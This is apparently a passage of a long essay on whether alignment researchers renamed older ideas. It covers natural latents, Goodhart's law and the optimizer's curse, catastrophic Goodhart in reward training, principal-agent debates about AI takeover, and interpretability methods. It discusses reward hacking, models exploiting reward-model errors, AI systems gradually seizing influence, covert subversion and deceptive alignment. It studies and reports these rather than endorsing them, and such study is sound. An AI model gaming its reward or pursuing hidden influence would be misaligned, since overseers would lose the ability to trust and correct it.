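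If each observation determines Alice's latent, then the observations share the information in it. Bob's latent accounts for everything they share, so it must determine hers. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since either trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent is therefore guaranteed to be a function of Bob's only if each observation determines it.

The result also holds approximately when its conditions are slightly violated. If mediation fails by ε₁ bits and redundancy by ε₂, Bob's latent leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. In one example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000. Seeing only the second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias would therefore leave at most about 0.12 bits.

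This answers the complaints about infinite limits and informal proofs, but not the other two. Alice and Bob must still agree beforehand on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, and nothing guarantees that anyone could compute the translation in practice. Wentworth himself had pointed out another limit in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024).

The literature review had not improved. The paper's reference list has five items: an essay by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, Judea Pearl's textbook on causality and three works on neural networks. Yet both conditions come from *common information*, a well-known topic in information theory. In 1973 Péter Gács and János Körner studied the most information you can recover from either of two variables alone, which is the redundancy condition. Two years later Aaron Wyner studied the least information that makes two variables independent,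 which is the mediation condition. The charge of rediscovery fits these two conditions better than it fits anything in the 2023 review. It does not apply to Wentworth and Lorell's use of them to state when one agent's concepts translate into another's.

### A flawed proof and its replacement

About a year earlier, a paper by Wentworth and Lorell had used a looser kind of natural latent that can contain random noise. Each observation must give as much information about such a latent as both together, but need not determine it. In the forum version of *Natural Latents*, they called the earlier paper "mediocre" because the looser definition gave weaker guarantees. They suspected that the difference hardly mattered, because they thought that whenever a loose natural latent existed, a strict one should exist too, with errors at most a fixed multiple of the loose one's.

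In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof. Four months later they closed the bounty with their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, which put the multiple at roughly 9. They expected it to be "foundational for basically all of our work on natural latents going forward".

Alfred and Jeremy had meant to try for the bounty, but studied the published proof instead, hoping to improve the multiple. After about 20 hours they found a fatal flaw, which they describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. One step was supposed to increase the error only slightly, but with Lorell's help they found counterexamples in which the increase had no limit. Wentworth and Lorell added corrections to their posts. Their theorem about Alice and Bob still held, but they could no longer say that using the strict definition lost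 no generality.

Alfred and Jeremy could not repair the proof, though their numerical searches suggested that the conjecture was true, with a multiple of about 1.82. In August 2026 Lorell published a new proof with a multiple of 1,771. He had produced it with language models over about a month, and the proof checker Lean verified it. Another reader, who had independently written a formal version of the conjecture, confirmed that the proof also settled that version. Readers working with AI models then lowered the multiple to below 7. One of them also proved that it must be greater than 2, so the numerical searches had missed the worst cases.

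This episode counts against the charge that forum readers are too sympathetic to be critical, because people who wanted the result to be true checked the proof line by line and refuted it. It also supports the reviewers' argument for precision. Alfred and Jeremy could find the flaw because the proof stated each step and how much error it was supposed to add, while the 2022 sketches contained much less that a critic could test.

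None of this shows that learning systems find natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell offer only an intuitive argument that they do, based on the idea that a system with limited capacity will tend to keep the smallest summary that still predicts well. A commenter on the 2023 review had said that the theory needed to examine the learning process itself. Academic researchers have since done so for one simple case. Ziyin and Chuang explain a proof that certain linear neural networks, trained by the usual method, learn the same internal representation up to a rotation, even if they differ in size and training data. The proof also suggests at least six ways this agreement can fail.

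## Proxy goals: what statisticians and economists already knew

The literature on common information is specialised, so a newcomer could easily miss it. The next case rests on a more familiar idea, that optimising a measure of what you want may not get you what you want. Forum writers usually call this *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 article by Marilyn Strathern on British universities.

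Forum writers call the problem Goodhart's law, after an economist, so they weren't hiding where the idea came from. But statisticians had already worked out one version of it under other names, and economists had a detailed theory of how to pay people whose work is hard to measure.

### Four ways a measure can fail

Scott Garrabrant, the first author of "Logical Induction", posted his "Goodhart Taxonomy" in December 2017. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, expanded it into a short paper. They imagine somebody who has a goal but can observe only a proxy for it, and who therefore picks options with a high proxy score. They name four ways this can go wrong:

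- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so options with high scores tend to have large errors in their favour.
- Extremal: very high scores occur only in unusual conditions, where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for.
- Causal: an intervention breaks the connection between the proxy and the goal. A teacher who alters grades raises them without anyone learning more.
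- Adversarial: other people exploit the proxy for their own ends. According to one story, which may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras.

The paper's seven references include Goodhart's article, one by Donald Campbell on the corruption of social indicators, a book on the cobra story and two LessWrong posts, but no work of statistical theory. Manheim and Garrabrant do say that statisticians know a form of the extremal problem as "out of sample prediction". They also say that Campbell's law arguably came before Goodhart's, and that their categories do not match what either man originally discussed. The extremal and adversarial types are therefore mostly borrowed, and the paper acknowledges this.

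The causal type is closer to a new name for an existing idea. Researchers in causal inference start from the difference between observing a variable and intervening on it, but the paper cites none of them. It mentions the Lucas critique, an argument in economics that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another, but gives no reference.

### The best of a thousand options

The regressional type has the longest history. Francis Galton described regression to the mean in the nineteenth century, after noticing that very tall parents tend to have children shorter than themselves. The same thing happens whenever you select on a noisy score.

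Suppose you measure 1,000 options and choose the one with the highest score. Their true values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each measurement adds an independent error with the same distribution. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is on average about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6. Value and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average half of the winning score is error and the winner's true value is about 2.3.

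This will disappoint anyone who expected 4.6, but an option picked at random would be worth 0 on average. Searching more options still helps, since the best of a million would score about 6.9 and be worth about 3.4.

If you pick the option with the highest estimated value, that estimate will be too high on average, even if no single estimate is biased. Decision analysts call the resulting disappointment the *optimizer's curse*, a name from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). For example, if three options each have a true value of 0 and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85.

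Smith and Winkler also proposed a Bayesian remedy, which they called "disciplined skepticism". You move each estimate towards what you would have expected before measuring, and move noisier estimates further. In the example with 1,000 options, this means halving every score. The winner's corrected score is 2.3, which is what you will get on average.

Halving every score doesn't change the ranking, but the correction can change your choice when some measurements are noisier than others. Suppose option A scores 3 with an error variance of 1, and option B scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25. The corrected estimates are 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 for A and 2 ÷ 1.25 = 1.6 for B, so B is the better choice.

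Manheim and Garrabrant's paper contains no such correction. It calls the regressional effect the most fundamental of the four and says "it cannot be avoided". The gap between score and value is indeed unavoidable, but you can correct for it. Garrabrant knew this by the following year. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which he co-wrote, calls the regressional type the easiest to beat: "just use Bayes!"

The connection was also known on the forums. A LessWrong post had explained the optimizer's curse and its remedy in 2011, citing Smith and Winkler. In July 2018, *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* combined the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law under the name "Goodhart's curse", and noted that people also called the result "regressional Goodharting". The regressional type is therefore a known problem under a new name. Manheim and Garrabrant claimed no new theorem, but a reader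 who looked up the term in their paper would not have found the Bayesian correction.

Academics have had the same trouble. In a blog post, *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman recalls that he and two colleagues published a paper in 2007, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", that overlapped a lot with Smith and Winkler's. The two teams had worked independently, and he thought they could have produced something better together. Other authors have cited Gelman's paper three times in nearly 20 years. The basic idea was older still, since Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer’s Curse* cites a 1971 paper on competitive bidding and a 1974 note on biased revenue estimates. Peer review also missed an error in Smith and Winkler's simulation. They corrected the affected figures in February 2007, and their qualitative conclusions stood.

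### Errors with heavy tails

The taxonomy left open how bad a regressional failure can get. Arbital's page on Goodhart's curse noted that nobody had yet convincingly written out the exact conditions for it. Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa tried to do so in a May 2023 LessWrong post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* They kept the model in which a score is the true value plus an independent error, and asked what happens to the true value as the required score rises.

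Whether the true value keeps rising with the score depends on the *tails* of the error's distribution, or how quickly the probability of an extreme error falls. A normal distribution has light tails. Of the draws at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% are at least five above it. The most likely way to get a very high score is therefore a combination of a fairly high value and a fairly large error, so the true value keeps rising with the score. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability falls more slowly than any exponential. If the error has heavy tails and the value does not, almost every very high score comes from an enormous error.

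For example, suppose that true values are normal as before, but the chance of an error greater than *x* falls in proportion to 1/*x*³. Options that score above 20 then have an average true value of about 0.15, and options that score above 100 average about 0.03. With normal errors, a score of 20 would have indicated a value of 10. Thomas and Kwa called this "catastrophic Goodhart" because, in the limit, selecting by score does no better than not selecting. One reader objected that doing no better than before is not really a catastrophe.

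*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), the NeurIPS paper that came out of this work, applied it to reinforcement learning from human feedback. This method trains a language model to produce outputs that a second model, the reward model, rates highly. Because the reward model makes mistakes, developers penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. They measure this distance by the *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities that the original and trained models give to each output.

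Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can fail when the reward model's errors have heavy tails. Suppose the original model has a 1/*x*³ chance of producing an output that the reward model overrates by more than *x*. A second model behaves the same way, except that one in 1,000 of its outputs is overrated by more than 10,000. Its average reward is more than 10 higher, yet its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.02 nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit). If the errors are even larger and proportionally rarer, the divergence approaches zero while the gain in reward remains, so the model can earn a large reward without becoming any more useful.

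The result about the penalty is a real extension. It builds on established probability theory, which Kwa and colleagues acknowledge by citing a textbook on heavy-tailed distributions that they say contains many similar results. The related work section of the 2023 post listed mostly other forum posts and two machine learning papers. Someone who started from the textbook could probably have answered Arbital's question years earlier.

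It is less clear whether the theorem describes actual reward models. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models on tens of thousands of texts, and the rewards looked mostly normally distributed, which suggests light tails. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. A model that produced the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

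In theory, optimisation keeps helping if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. But Gao and colleagues had earlier found that optimising hard against small reward models made the results worse. Kwa and colleagues thought this was probably because errors are not independent of value. A reader of the 2023 post had already called independence implausible, pointing out that smiling faces are a good sign of human happiness until the world contains more models of faces than people.

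The paper gives a simple example of why dependence between error and true value matters. The errors average zero at every level of true value, but only options with values between −1 and 1 have any error. Nearly all of the very highest scores belong to these mediocre options, no matter how hard you select. According to a footnote, the average true value tends to 0 in this example, but it tends to 1, because an option near the top of that range needs a smaller error to reach a very high score. The mistake does not affect the argument, but neither forum readers nor conference reviewers caught it.

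Other researchers have since developed the mathematics. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm, and proves that the tails determine which one applies. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence. It cites both the taxonomy paper and "Catastrophic Goodhart", so work that began on the forums is now part of the literature that new authors have to search.

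### A worker with two tasks

Economists approach the problem through employment. A *principal* delegates work to an *agent*, who has their own interests and knows things the principal can't observe. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed an agent who has several tasks, some easier to measure than others. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains that two tasks are substitutes when effort on one raises the cost of further effort on the other. If the tasks are substitutes and the principal pays for the measured one, the agent will neglect the unmeasured one.

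Suppose a teacher has ten hours a week to divide between preparing pupils for a standardised test and teaching them to solve unfamiliar problems. The school can measure only the test results. Each kind of teaching is worth the square root of the hours spent on it, because returns diminish. A teacher on a fixed salary who finds both equally tiring has no reason to favour either, and will divide the time as the school asks. If the school asks for five hours on each, the total value is √5 + √5, or about 4.5.

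Now the school pays a bonus for test results, and the teacher spends all ten hours preparing for the test. The measured part rises from about 2.2 to 3.2, but the total falls from 4.5 to 3.2. The teacher would have to work 20 hours to bring the total back to 4.5. A fixed salary can therefore be better than a bonus, even though the test accurately measures what it tests.

A misspecified reward works in much the same way. The designer is the principal, the AI system is the agent and the reward function is the contract. Paul Christiano, one of the advisers who had reviewed MIRI's papers, relied on the same mechanism in an influential 2019 forum post. He argued that machine learning would make easily measured goals ever easier to pursue and widen the gap between them and the goals people care about. He took it for granted that measurable goals are already easier to pursue, so he wasn't presenting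 Holmström and Milgrom's result as his own. His new claim was about how far the gap would grow and what would follow.

Holmström and Milgrom's economic model differs from most forum accounts in two ways. The employer in the model knows about the unmeasured task and designs the pay with it in mind, whereas the designer of an AI system may not realise what the reward leaves out. Human agents also already have their own interests when they are hired, whereas an AI system gets its goals from training.

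Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model directly to AI and admit that its main insight "is not new in economics". They assume that an AI system is driven partly by its evaluation and partly by what its designer wants. If the two count equally, the unmeasured task in the teacher example keeps only half its proper weight, and the system gives it two of the ten hours. Wang and Huang usefully add that designers can often inspect a reward model, whereas employers cannot inspect most measures of performance, so designers could predict which qualities a system will neglect.

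They also claim to prove that the distortion grows without limit as a system gets more tools, because more and more qualities go unmeasured. This does not follow from their model, so overstatement evidently occurs outside the forums too. With two equally valuable qualities, one of them measured, the system loses about 5% of the achievable value. With 100 qualities and still only one measured, it loses about 0.5%, because it discounts the other 99 equally and so divides its effort among them correctly.

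### Rewards as incomplete contracts

The fullest early attempt to bring this economics into alignment was *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Hadfield, a professor of law and economics. They started from the fact that a contract can almost never cover every situation, because the people who write it can't think of everything, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify some of the facts that matter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued that reward functions have gaps for similar reasons, and that misspecification is therefore "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

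If some gaps between the reward and the designer's goal will always remain, improving the reward for one measurable task may make the overall result worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a self-driving car, which is easy to reward for arriving quickly but hard to reward for helping traffic to flow. The designer may therefore need to reward speed less than would seem best if speed were considered alone. Designers who treated each misspecified reward only as a mistake to correct could miss this, which is the clearest practical loss from not starting with the economics.

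Another part of the paper draws on legal scholarship. Suppose you pay somebody to carry boxes across a room, and a vase appears in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker will walk around the vase because they know that courts, employers and ordinary manners all supply terms the contract leaves out. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjectured that any robust solution to alignment would need AI systems that can consult such outside norms.

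They cite economists and lawyers throughout and credit Omohundro and MIRI's researchers for points about AI, but they offer no new theorem. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes their work as mostly a conceptual framework and turns the idea into an optimisation problem that a programmer can solve.

### Hanson's challenge

The economist Robin Hanson thought that agency theory counted against the forum's arguments about AI risk. In Christiano's scenario, AI systems gradually take over more of the economy and government while pursuing measurable targets such as profits or the number of complaints. Some systems come to seek influence for its own sake, and humans eventually lose control. Hanson replied on his blog in April 2019 with *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*

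Agents can earn *agency rents*, payments beyond the minimum needed to hire them, when the principal can't see everything they know and do. Hanson found it plausible that these rents, and the other losses from delegating, grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. On that view, if AI systems did twice as much for us, we would lose about twice as much to them and still be better off. He took Christiano to be predicting that the losses would grow so fast that people would end up far worse off than if they had never delegated.

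Hanson wrote that the academic literature "has not found that smarter agents are more problematic, all else equal". Its models typically assume perfectly rational agents and find modest rents. He imagined a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers and doubted that the child would do worse with more capable ones. He argued that anyone who thought AI was radically different had the burden of showing why.

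Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, answered in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* that advisers had deposed many child monarchs. Edward V of England lost his throne to his own protector, Richard III, and was probably murdered. Armstrong argued that economists study situations where strong institutions punish an agent who goes too far, and that nobody can assume institutions can restrain powerful AI. A commenter pointed out that a list of deposed children proves little. Testing Hanson's claim would require knowing whether advisers deposed children more often than adults. Armstrong's point about institutions does not depend on the list, though.

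Another commenter noticed a gap in Hanson's use of the literature, since a model that assumes everybody is perfectly rational can't show what happens when the agent becomes smarter than the principal. Hanson replied that some models did have less rational principals and perfectly rational agents, and that these did not produce huge rents either. When a reader asked which ones, Hanson posted a link to a search for papers on principals and agents, and later three specific papers. The reader reported that in all three the principal was at least as rational as the agent, so the expert's citations did not support his claim.

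### The forum's literature review

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the question in a February 2020 LessWrong post, for which they searched the principal-agent literature, consulted several economists, and asked Christiano what he had meant. Christiano did not think his scenario required unusually high rents, since AI systems could earn ordinary rents, build up wealth and influence over time, and later use them in ways that harmed people. Principal-agent models measure how much rent an agent can extract, but not what it does with that rent. Hanson's criticism therefore rested partly on a misreading, though Carlier and Davidson thought the misreading was reasonable given Christiano's wording.

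Carlier and Davidson also considered the older scenario, associated with Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI does something catastrophic that its designers never anticipated. Almost all the models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, which excludes this scenario without providing evidence against it. Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. They concluded that existing theory offered little insight into either scenario, but that new models could help estimate how much AI systems would be able to extract.

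Hanson objected in the comments that one can complain about unrealistic assumptions in any theory. He argued that real employers are often unaware of what their employees might do, so economists would have had good reason to include this in their models if models without it had failed to explain real agency problems. Carlier and Davidson replied that the economists they had consulted found models with this feature uninformative, because the conclusions follow almost immediately from the assumptions. Hanson answered that this is also true of supply and demand. His answer is a fair defence of building such models, but it isn't evidence about an agent much more capable than any employee.

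The comments also improved the review. One reader asked why imperfect monitoring should produce rents at all, since a principal who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer may leave the agent with none. Carlier and Davidson agreed that they had overstated the claim that agents "will" get some rents, and changed the word to "could". The editor who selected the post for wider circulation praised it but asked how they had searched. Their main findings were that certain papers do not exist, and nobody could check this without the search terms.

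The review is the clearest example in this case of forum writers doing what their critics ask. They found that economists had not already answered their question. The forum therefore lost less by ignoring agency theory than Hanson suggested, although earlier attention to it might have led Christiano to separate the rents from their later use from the start.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists had already defined the behaviour that AI researchers describe with terms such as "covert subversion" and "deferred subversion", in which a system secretly pursues its own goals. It points to mechanism design, the theory of how to set rules for people with private information. If the definitions match, AI researchers have renamed a known problem and should look at the remedies economists have proposed. But economists usually assume that the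 agent's interests differ from the principal's, while AI researchers also have to find out whether a given system has such goals at all.

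## Interpretability research accused of renaming old ideas

The main charge against a much larger body of forum writing on the insides of neural networks is also that it renames old ideas. A network's behaviour depends on its *weights*, often billions of numbers that it acquires in training. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every weight and every *activation* (the intermediate numbers it computes from an input) and still not know why it gives a particular answer. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out from these numbers what the network computes.

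Chris Olah, one of the advisers who had reviewed MIRI's papers, coined the term *mechanistic interpretability* in 2020, according to *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field by two language model researchers (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024). Olah's colleagues later compared the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. One well-known result concerns *induction heads*, components of a language model that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. Until mid-2023, researchers in the field shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops.

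### Casper's list

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher who considered himself a member of the AI safety community, accused its interpretability researchers of isolating themselves. He made the accusation in the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, twelve forum posts on whether interpretability tools helped engineers. He had often heard people in the community advise newcomers to start projects instead of reading much literature. He had also co-written a survey of more than 300 works on the inner structure of networks, in which only four of the 21 subsections drew significantly on the safety community's work and only one was about "circuits", that community's favourite approach.

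The fifth post listed ideas that Casper thought the community had "reinvented, reframed, or renamed". Some fit that description much better than others.

### Superposition and entanglement

A single neuron in a network may respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues called such neurons *polysemantic*. A common explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept with a combination of neurons.

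Suppose two neurons have to store three concepts. Their activations are a point on a plane, and each concept is an arrow of length 1, with the arrows 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is present, the point is at the tip of the first arrow. Measuring its position along each arrow gives readings of 1, −½ and −½, and if the network sets negative readings to zero, the result is exactly right. If the first two concepts are both present, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so both register at half strength. The scheme works well as long as the concepts rarely occur together.

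Casper pointed out that machine learning researchers had studied "entangled" representations since at least 2012, and that by 2022 there was enough of this work to fill a survey. A representation is entangled if its neurons mix separate factors, such as an object's size and its colour. Olah's 2020 paper mentioned this literature without citing any of it. Casper also found a 2016 paper that had already used "superposition" to describe the lists of numbers that represent words with several meanings.

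Entanglement closely matches the idea of polysemantic neurons, but it matches superposition less well. If one neuron records size plus colour and another records size minus colour, the representation is entangled. With only two factors in two neurons, adding and subtracting the neurons' values separates size from colour. If two neurons represent three concepts, no such recombination can give each concept its own neuron. Superposition therefore attributes the mixing to a shortage of neurons, which entanglement doesn't require.

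A commenter asked whether any older paper on entanglement had made the same points and run similar experiments. They saw nothing wrong with two groups using different names, and joked that somebody in academia always grumbles about missing citations. Casper answered that the problem was more than missing citations, because the new vocabulary had started a separate line of research. He said the difference in terminology had confused and limited him, and that the older literature had produced useful methods for making networks easier to interpret, while the safety community had not. He didn't name an earlier paper with the same experiments.

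He acknowledged that Olah's group knew the older literature and had discussed it much more thoroughly in 2022. But he complained about another of the group's methods from that year, which makes the neurons in a layer compete so that each represents fewer things. Networks such as AlexNet, a famous image classifier from 2012, had used competition between neurons for years, and the group's paper on the method barely acknowledged this.

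### Explanations as programs

Casper's most ambitious comparison was with *program synthesis*, automatically writing a program from a description of what it should do, such as sample inputs and outputs. He divided mechanistic interpretability into proposing an explanation of a network and testing it. He argued that proposing an explanation was much like program synthesis, because a precise explanation is in effect a small program. If the researcher starts from the weights, the task is more like translating between programming languages.

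Computer scientists know that both tasks are hard. Ten possible instructions can form 100 billion billion different programs of twenty steps. Casper thought interpretability researchers had avoided this difficulty by choosing tasks so simple that a person could guess the program. He recommended borrowing existing methods that turn networks into decision trees or short programs, though he admitted that these had not scaled to large problems either.

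This is good advice but a weak example of reinvention. A synthesised program only has to give the right outputs, while an interpretability researcher wants the program that the network actually runs. Many different programs can sort a list, for example, and all produce the same result. One commenter called the accusation of reinventing or renaming "far too strong". Another noted that Olah and Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the field, had already written about reverse-engineering compiled software. Casper replied that they had used reverse-engineering as an analogy without taking any methods from it.

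Casper's next post accused the safety community of choosing flattering examples, studying only toy problems, using methods that needed a lot of expert labour, and producing nothing that engineers could use. He then challenged readers to recover the labelling rules that two small networks had learned, one of which classified images of handwritten digits. Two forum researchers posted solutions to both challenges that May. By Casper's account, this would be the first time anyone had explained a network's solution to a task they had not picked themselves, although he considered the challenges toy problems too.

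### Trojans, probes and pruned networks

A *trojan* is a hidden behaviour, triggered by a particular input, that an attacker plants in a network by tampering with its training data. *Deceptive alignment* is the feared case in which an AI behaves well in training while secretly pursuing other goals. Casper called detecting and fixing the two "almost identical" technical problems. A commenter disagreed, arguing that deception depends partly on how a system reasons, and that a deceptive system may not behave very differently from an honest one. In his closing summary, Casper called the two problems "not entirely equivalent". He had also said from the start that many safety researchers understood the connection, so this hardly counts as renaming.

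The clearest example of renaming on Casper's list is a method called "contrast-consistent search", though he called this criticism a nitpick. The method trains a classifier on a language model's activations, using pairs of true and false statements, to predict when the model will say something dishonest. This makes it a kind of *probe*, a simple classifier used to read information from a network's activations. The paper used that word but did not discuss the existing research on probes, and Casper thought "contrastive probing" would have been a clearer name.

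Some researchers looked for the important part of a network by removing everything it could do without, which others had long done under the name of network compression. Casper also warned that the remaining fragment may perform a task by itself that it does not perform inside the whole network. In a 2020 experiment, researchers got a network with random weights to perform a task just by deleting weights that hurt its performance. Casper added that such fragments should not be expected to work on new inputs, but when a reader asked why, he conceded that they might.

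Another reader defended reinvention, arguing that people can't absorb everything already written and that they learn general methods by working things out again. Casper accepted that this sometimes happens but saw no sign of it in these cases.

### Two tests for an explanation

A reader's comment pointed out the closest match, between *causal scrubbing* and *causal abstraction*, two similar ways of testing explanations. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published causal scrubbing as a series of forum posts in December 2022. Atticus Geiger and colleagues at Stanford had been working on causal abstraction since 2020.

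Someone might propose that a network adds three numbers by first adding the first two, storing the result in a certain group of neurons, and then adding the third. Geiger's test runs the network on one input, say 1, 2 and 3, but replaces the activations of those neurons with the ones they have when the input is 4, 5 and 6. If the explanation is right, the neurons now hold 9 instead of 3, and the network should return 9 + 3 = 12. If they actually hold only the first number, it will return 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 and the explanation fails. Geiger and colleagues call this swap an *interchange intervention*. They score an explanation by how often it correctly predicts the output after a random swap.

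Causal scrubbing makes only the swaps that should not change the output if the explanation is correct. For the input 1, 2 and 3, it could take the activations of those neurons from the input 3, 0 and 8, because 1 + 2 and 3 + 0 both equal 3. The network should still return 6. Every part of the network that is unimportant according to the explanation gets its activations from a random input. The algorithm does this throughout the network and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

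Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tested explanations of a small network that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. An explanation that named the three most important components kept 93% of the performance. Adding claims about how those components worked lowered the score to 72%. For induction heads in another small model, the simplest explanation kept only 35%, and a more complicated one kept 86%.

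In *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) found that causal scrubbing and Geiger's test each accept some explanations that the other rejects. For example, someone could claim that every part of a network matters and simply stores all the information it receives. Causal scrubbing always accepts this explanation, because it tests only swaps that should leave the output unchanged, and this explanation allows none. Geiger's test can make swaps that do change the output, so it can reject the explanation. But causal scrubbing follows each route through the network separately and can combine many more inputs (up to 51 in the parenthesis test), which may expose mistakes that Geiger's test misses. Early versions of Geiger's test changed only one part of the explanation at a time, and Jenner and colleagues constructed a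 wrong explanation that would pass them. Later versions allow several changes at once.

### The missing citation

The Redwood post discussed several related methods but not Geiger's. In a PDF version of the post, *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues wrote that "there hasn't been much work on" the question of how well an interpretation explains a network's behaviour. Yet Geiger's group had published a method for answering that question in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* traces the method to a 2020 paper and the group's later theory to a 2019 proposal by Beckers and Halpern.

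One forum reader mentioned the Stanford work under the Redwood post and was told it was "a pretty different algorithm". Another went through the differences and decided they were "differences in implementation of fundamentally the same idea", but later thought that the choice of swaps mattered more than this suggested. After the subject came up again under Casper's post, a member of the Redwood team said they had known Geiger's work well and considered it importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it. The Redwood post's related work section still doesn't mention it.

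The charge of rediscovery holds for the central idea of testing an explanation by swapping activations between inputs, but not for Redwood's algorithm. The authors already knew the earlier papers, so a literature search would not have helped. They needed someone, such as a referee, to insist on a comparison before publication. Three months later, one of them, Lawrence Chan, co-wrote the review that criticised Wentworth for engaging too little with existing work.

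Academic researchers included the comparison in their own theory. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) credit Redwood's posts and describe causal scrubbing in terms of causal abstraction. They say its "resampling ablations" are interchange interventions in which both inputs agree on the relevant part of the explanation. They add that causal scrubbing never changes anything in the explanation, so it does not establish that the explanation's parts correspond to the network's. A journal received the paper in January 2023 and published it in May 2025, almost two years after the forum comparison.

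Redwood's version did lead to something new. In a later comment on the post, one of its authors wrote that its main contribution had been negative results, which persuaded the team to give up interpretability a few months afterwards. This author thought other researchers rarely used the method because it made their explanations look bad, and believed the explanations really were unimpressive. The author also defended the new algorithm because it gives a single score for a whole explanation. Geiger's test does too, so the advantage must lie in making all the swaps together. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on artificial examples with known correct explanations. The method could identify true explanations and measure how wrong others were, but it also had limitations.

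### What language researchers already knew

Saphra and Wiegreffe make a broader version of Casper's complaint. In 2020, they write, most interpretability research studied image classifiers, usually by highlighting the pixels that mattered most. Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his approach, which was new in that field. But in 2021 his group turned to language models, which other researchers had been examining from the inside since at least 2016. Those researchers had held a popular workshop since 2018, and the main language processing conference added a track for their work in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe regard the newcomers' goals and methods as a direct continuation of this work.

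Interpretability researchers who ignore earlier work may repeat its mistakes, as the history of probing shows. Early researchers trained probes to find grammatical information in a network's activations and often succeeded. Others then found that many probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. A successful probe therefore didn't show that the network had learned the information, let alone used it. Specialists responded with better baselines and experiments that altered the activations. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the probes in recent mechanistic work are open to many of the same criticisms.

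Nanda's popular guide also misattributed activation patching, the general technique behind the swaps in both tests, to a 2022 paper. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its use on neural networks to two 2020 papers, one by Geiger's group.

Much of Saphra and Wiegreffe's evidence that specialists were annoyed comes from social media, where one professor joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". These critics had an interest in getting credit, and many of the parallels in *Mechanistic?* are similar aims or methods, not identical results. Saphra and Wiegreffe also acknowledge what the newcomers added. Earlier researchers had described individual attention heads, whereas the work on induction heads explained how pairs of them interact, and the newcomers more often confirmed such findings by intervening in the network. The older field also had no common standard for the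 forums to adopt. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of interpretability methods, says that most studies use ad hoc evaluations and share no theoretical foundations.

Alignment researchers and language researchers were isolated from each other. Many language researchers did not know the forum community existed, and some alignment researchers opposed publishing because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities.

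### Joint papers and peer review

Some forum results later passed peer review. In 2022 Nanda and Tom Lieberum posted an analysis of *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. Their small network added numbers and kept the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 50 gave 37. They found that it represented each number *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*) for a few values of *w*, and combined two numbers using the identity

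cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*).

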